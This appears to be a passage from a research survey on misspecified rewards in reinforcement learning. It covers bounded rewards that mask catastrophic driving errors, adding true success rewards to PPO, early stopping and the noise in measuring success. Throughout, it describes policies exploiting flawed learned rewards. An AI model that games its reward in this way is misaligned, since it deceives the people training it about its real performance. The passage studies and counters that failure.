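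Bounding a reward can also hide severe failures. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) trains a driving model to predict a path and gives it a reward of $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the average squared distance from the true path. Suppose one policy always has $e = 1$ and gets a reward of 0.5. Another has $e = 0.25$ in 90% of cases and $e = 9{,}999$ in the rest. The second policy averages about 0.72, so it ranks higher despite its catastrophic errors. In the experiments, a model trained with GRPO similarly had a higher average reward but more extreme errors. Across test cases, the reward ranked paths almost perfectly by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of errors into account, was only 0.08.

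Adding the true success reward to the learned reward can steer PPO towards finishing the task, but only if its weight is large enough. If the learned reward gives 2 for the overrated behaviour and 1 for success, adding a true reward of 1 makes both total 2. Even with a larger weight, the true reward has no effect on PPO until the agent succeeds. The agents that Huang and colleagues trained had a true success reward throughout and still often did worse than agents that only explored. The true reward is therefore a better safeguard for a policy that already succeeds sometimes, such as a robot policy pretrained on demonstrations.

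Stopping training when true success peaks helps only if success rises first. Moya and colleagues studied this in simulated one-step tasks, where they could set the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. At 10%, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so stopping at the right moment would have kept the gain. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning, and the best choice would have been not to train on that reward. On Assemble-Nut, no checkpoint from the run with the original instructions was worth keeping.

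It can also be hard to tell when the peak has passed. If a policy's true success rate is 35%, a test of 100 episodes measures it only to within about nine percentage points either way, so a small decline can go unnoticed for several tests. Running more test episodes reduces the uncertainty but uses the oracle more. Stopping training also leaves the reward unchanged, so a new policy trained on it can learn the same false behaviour.
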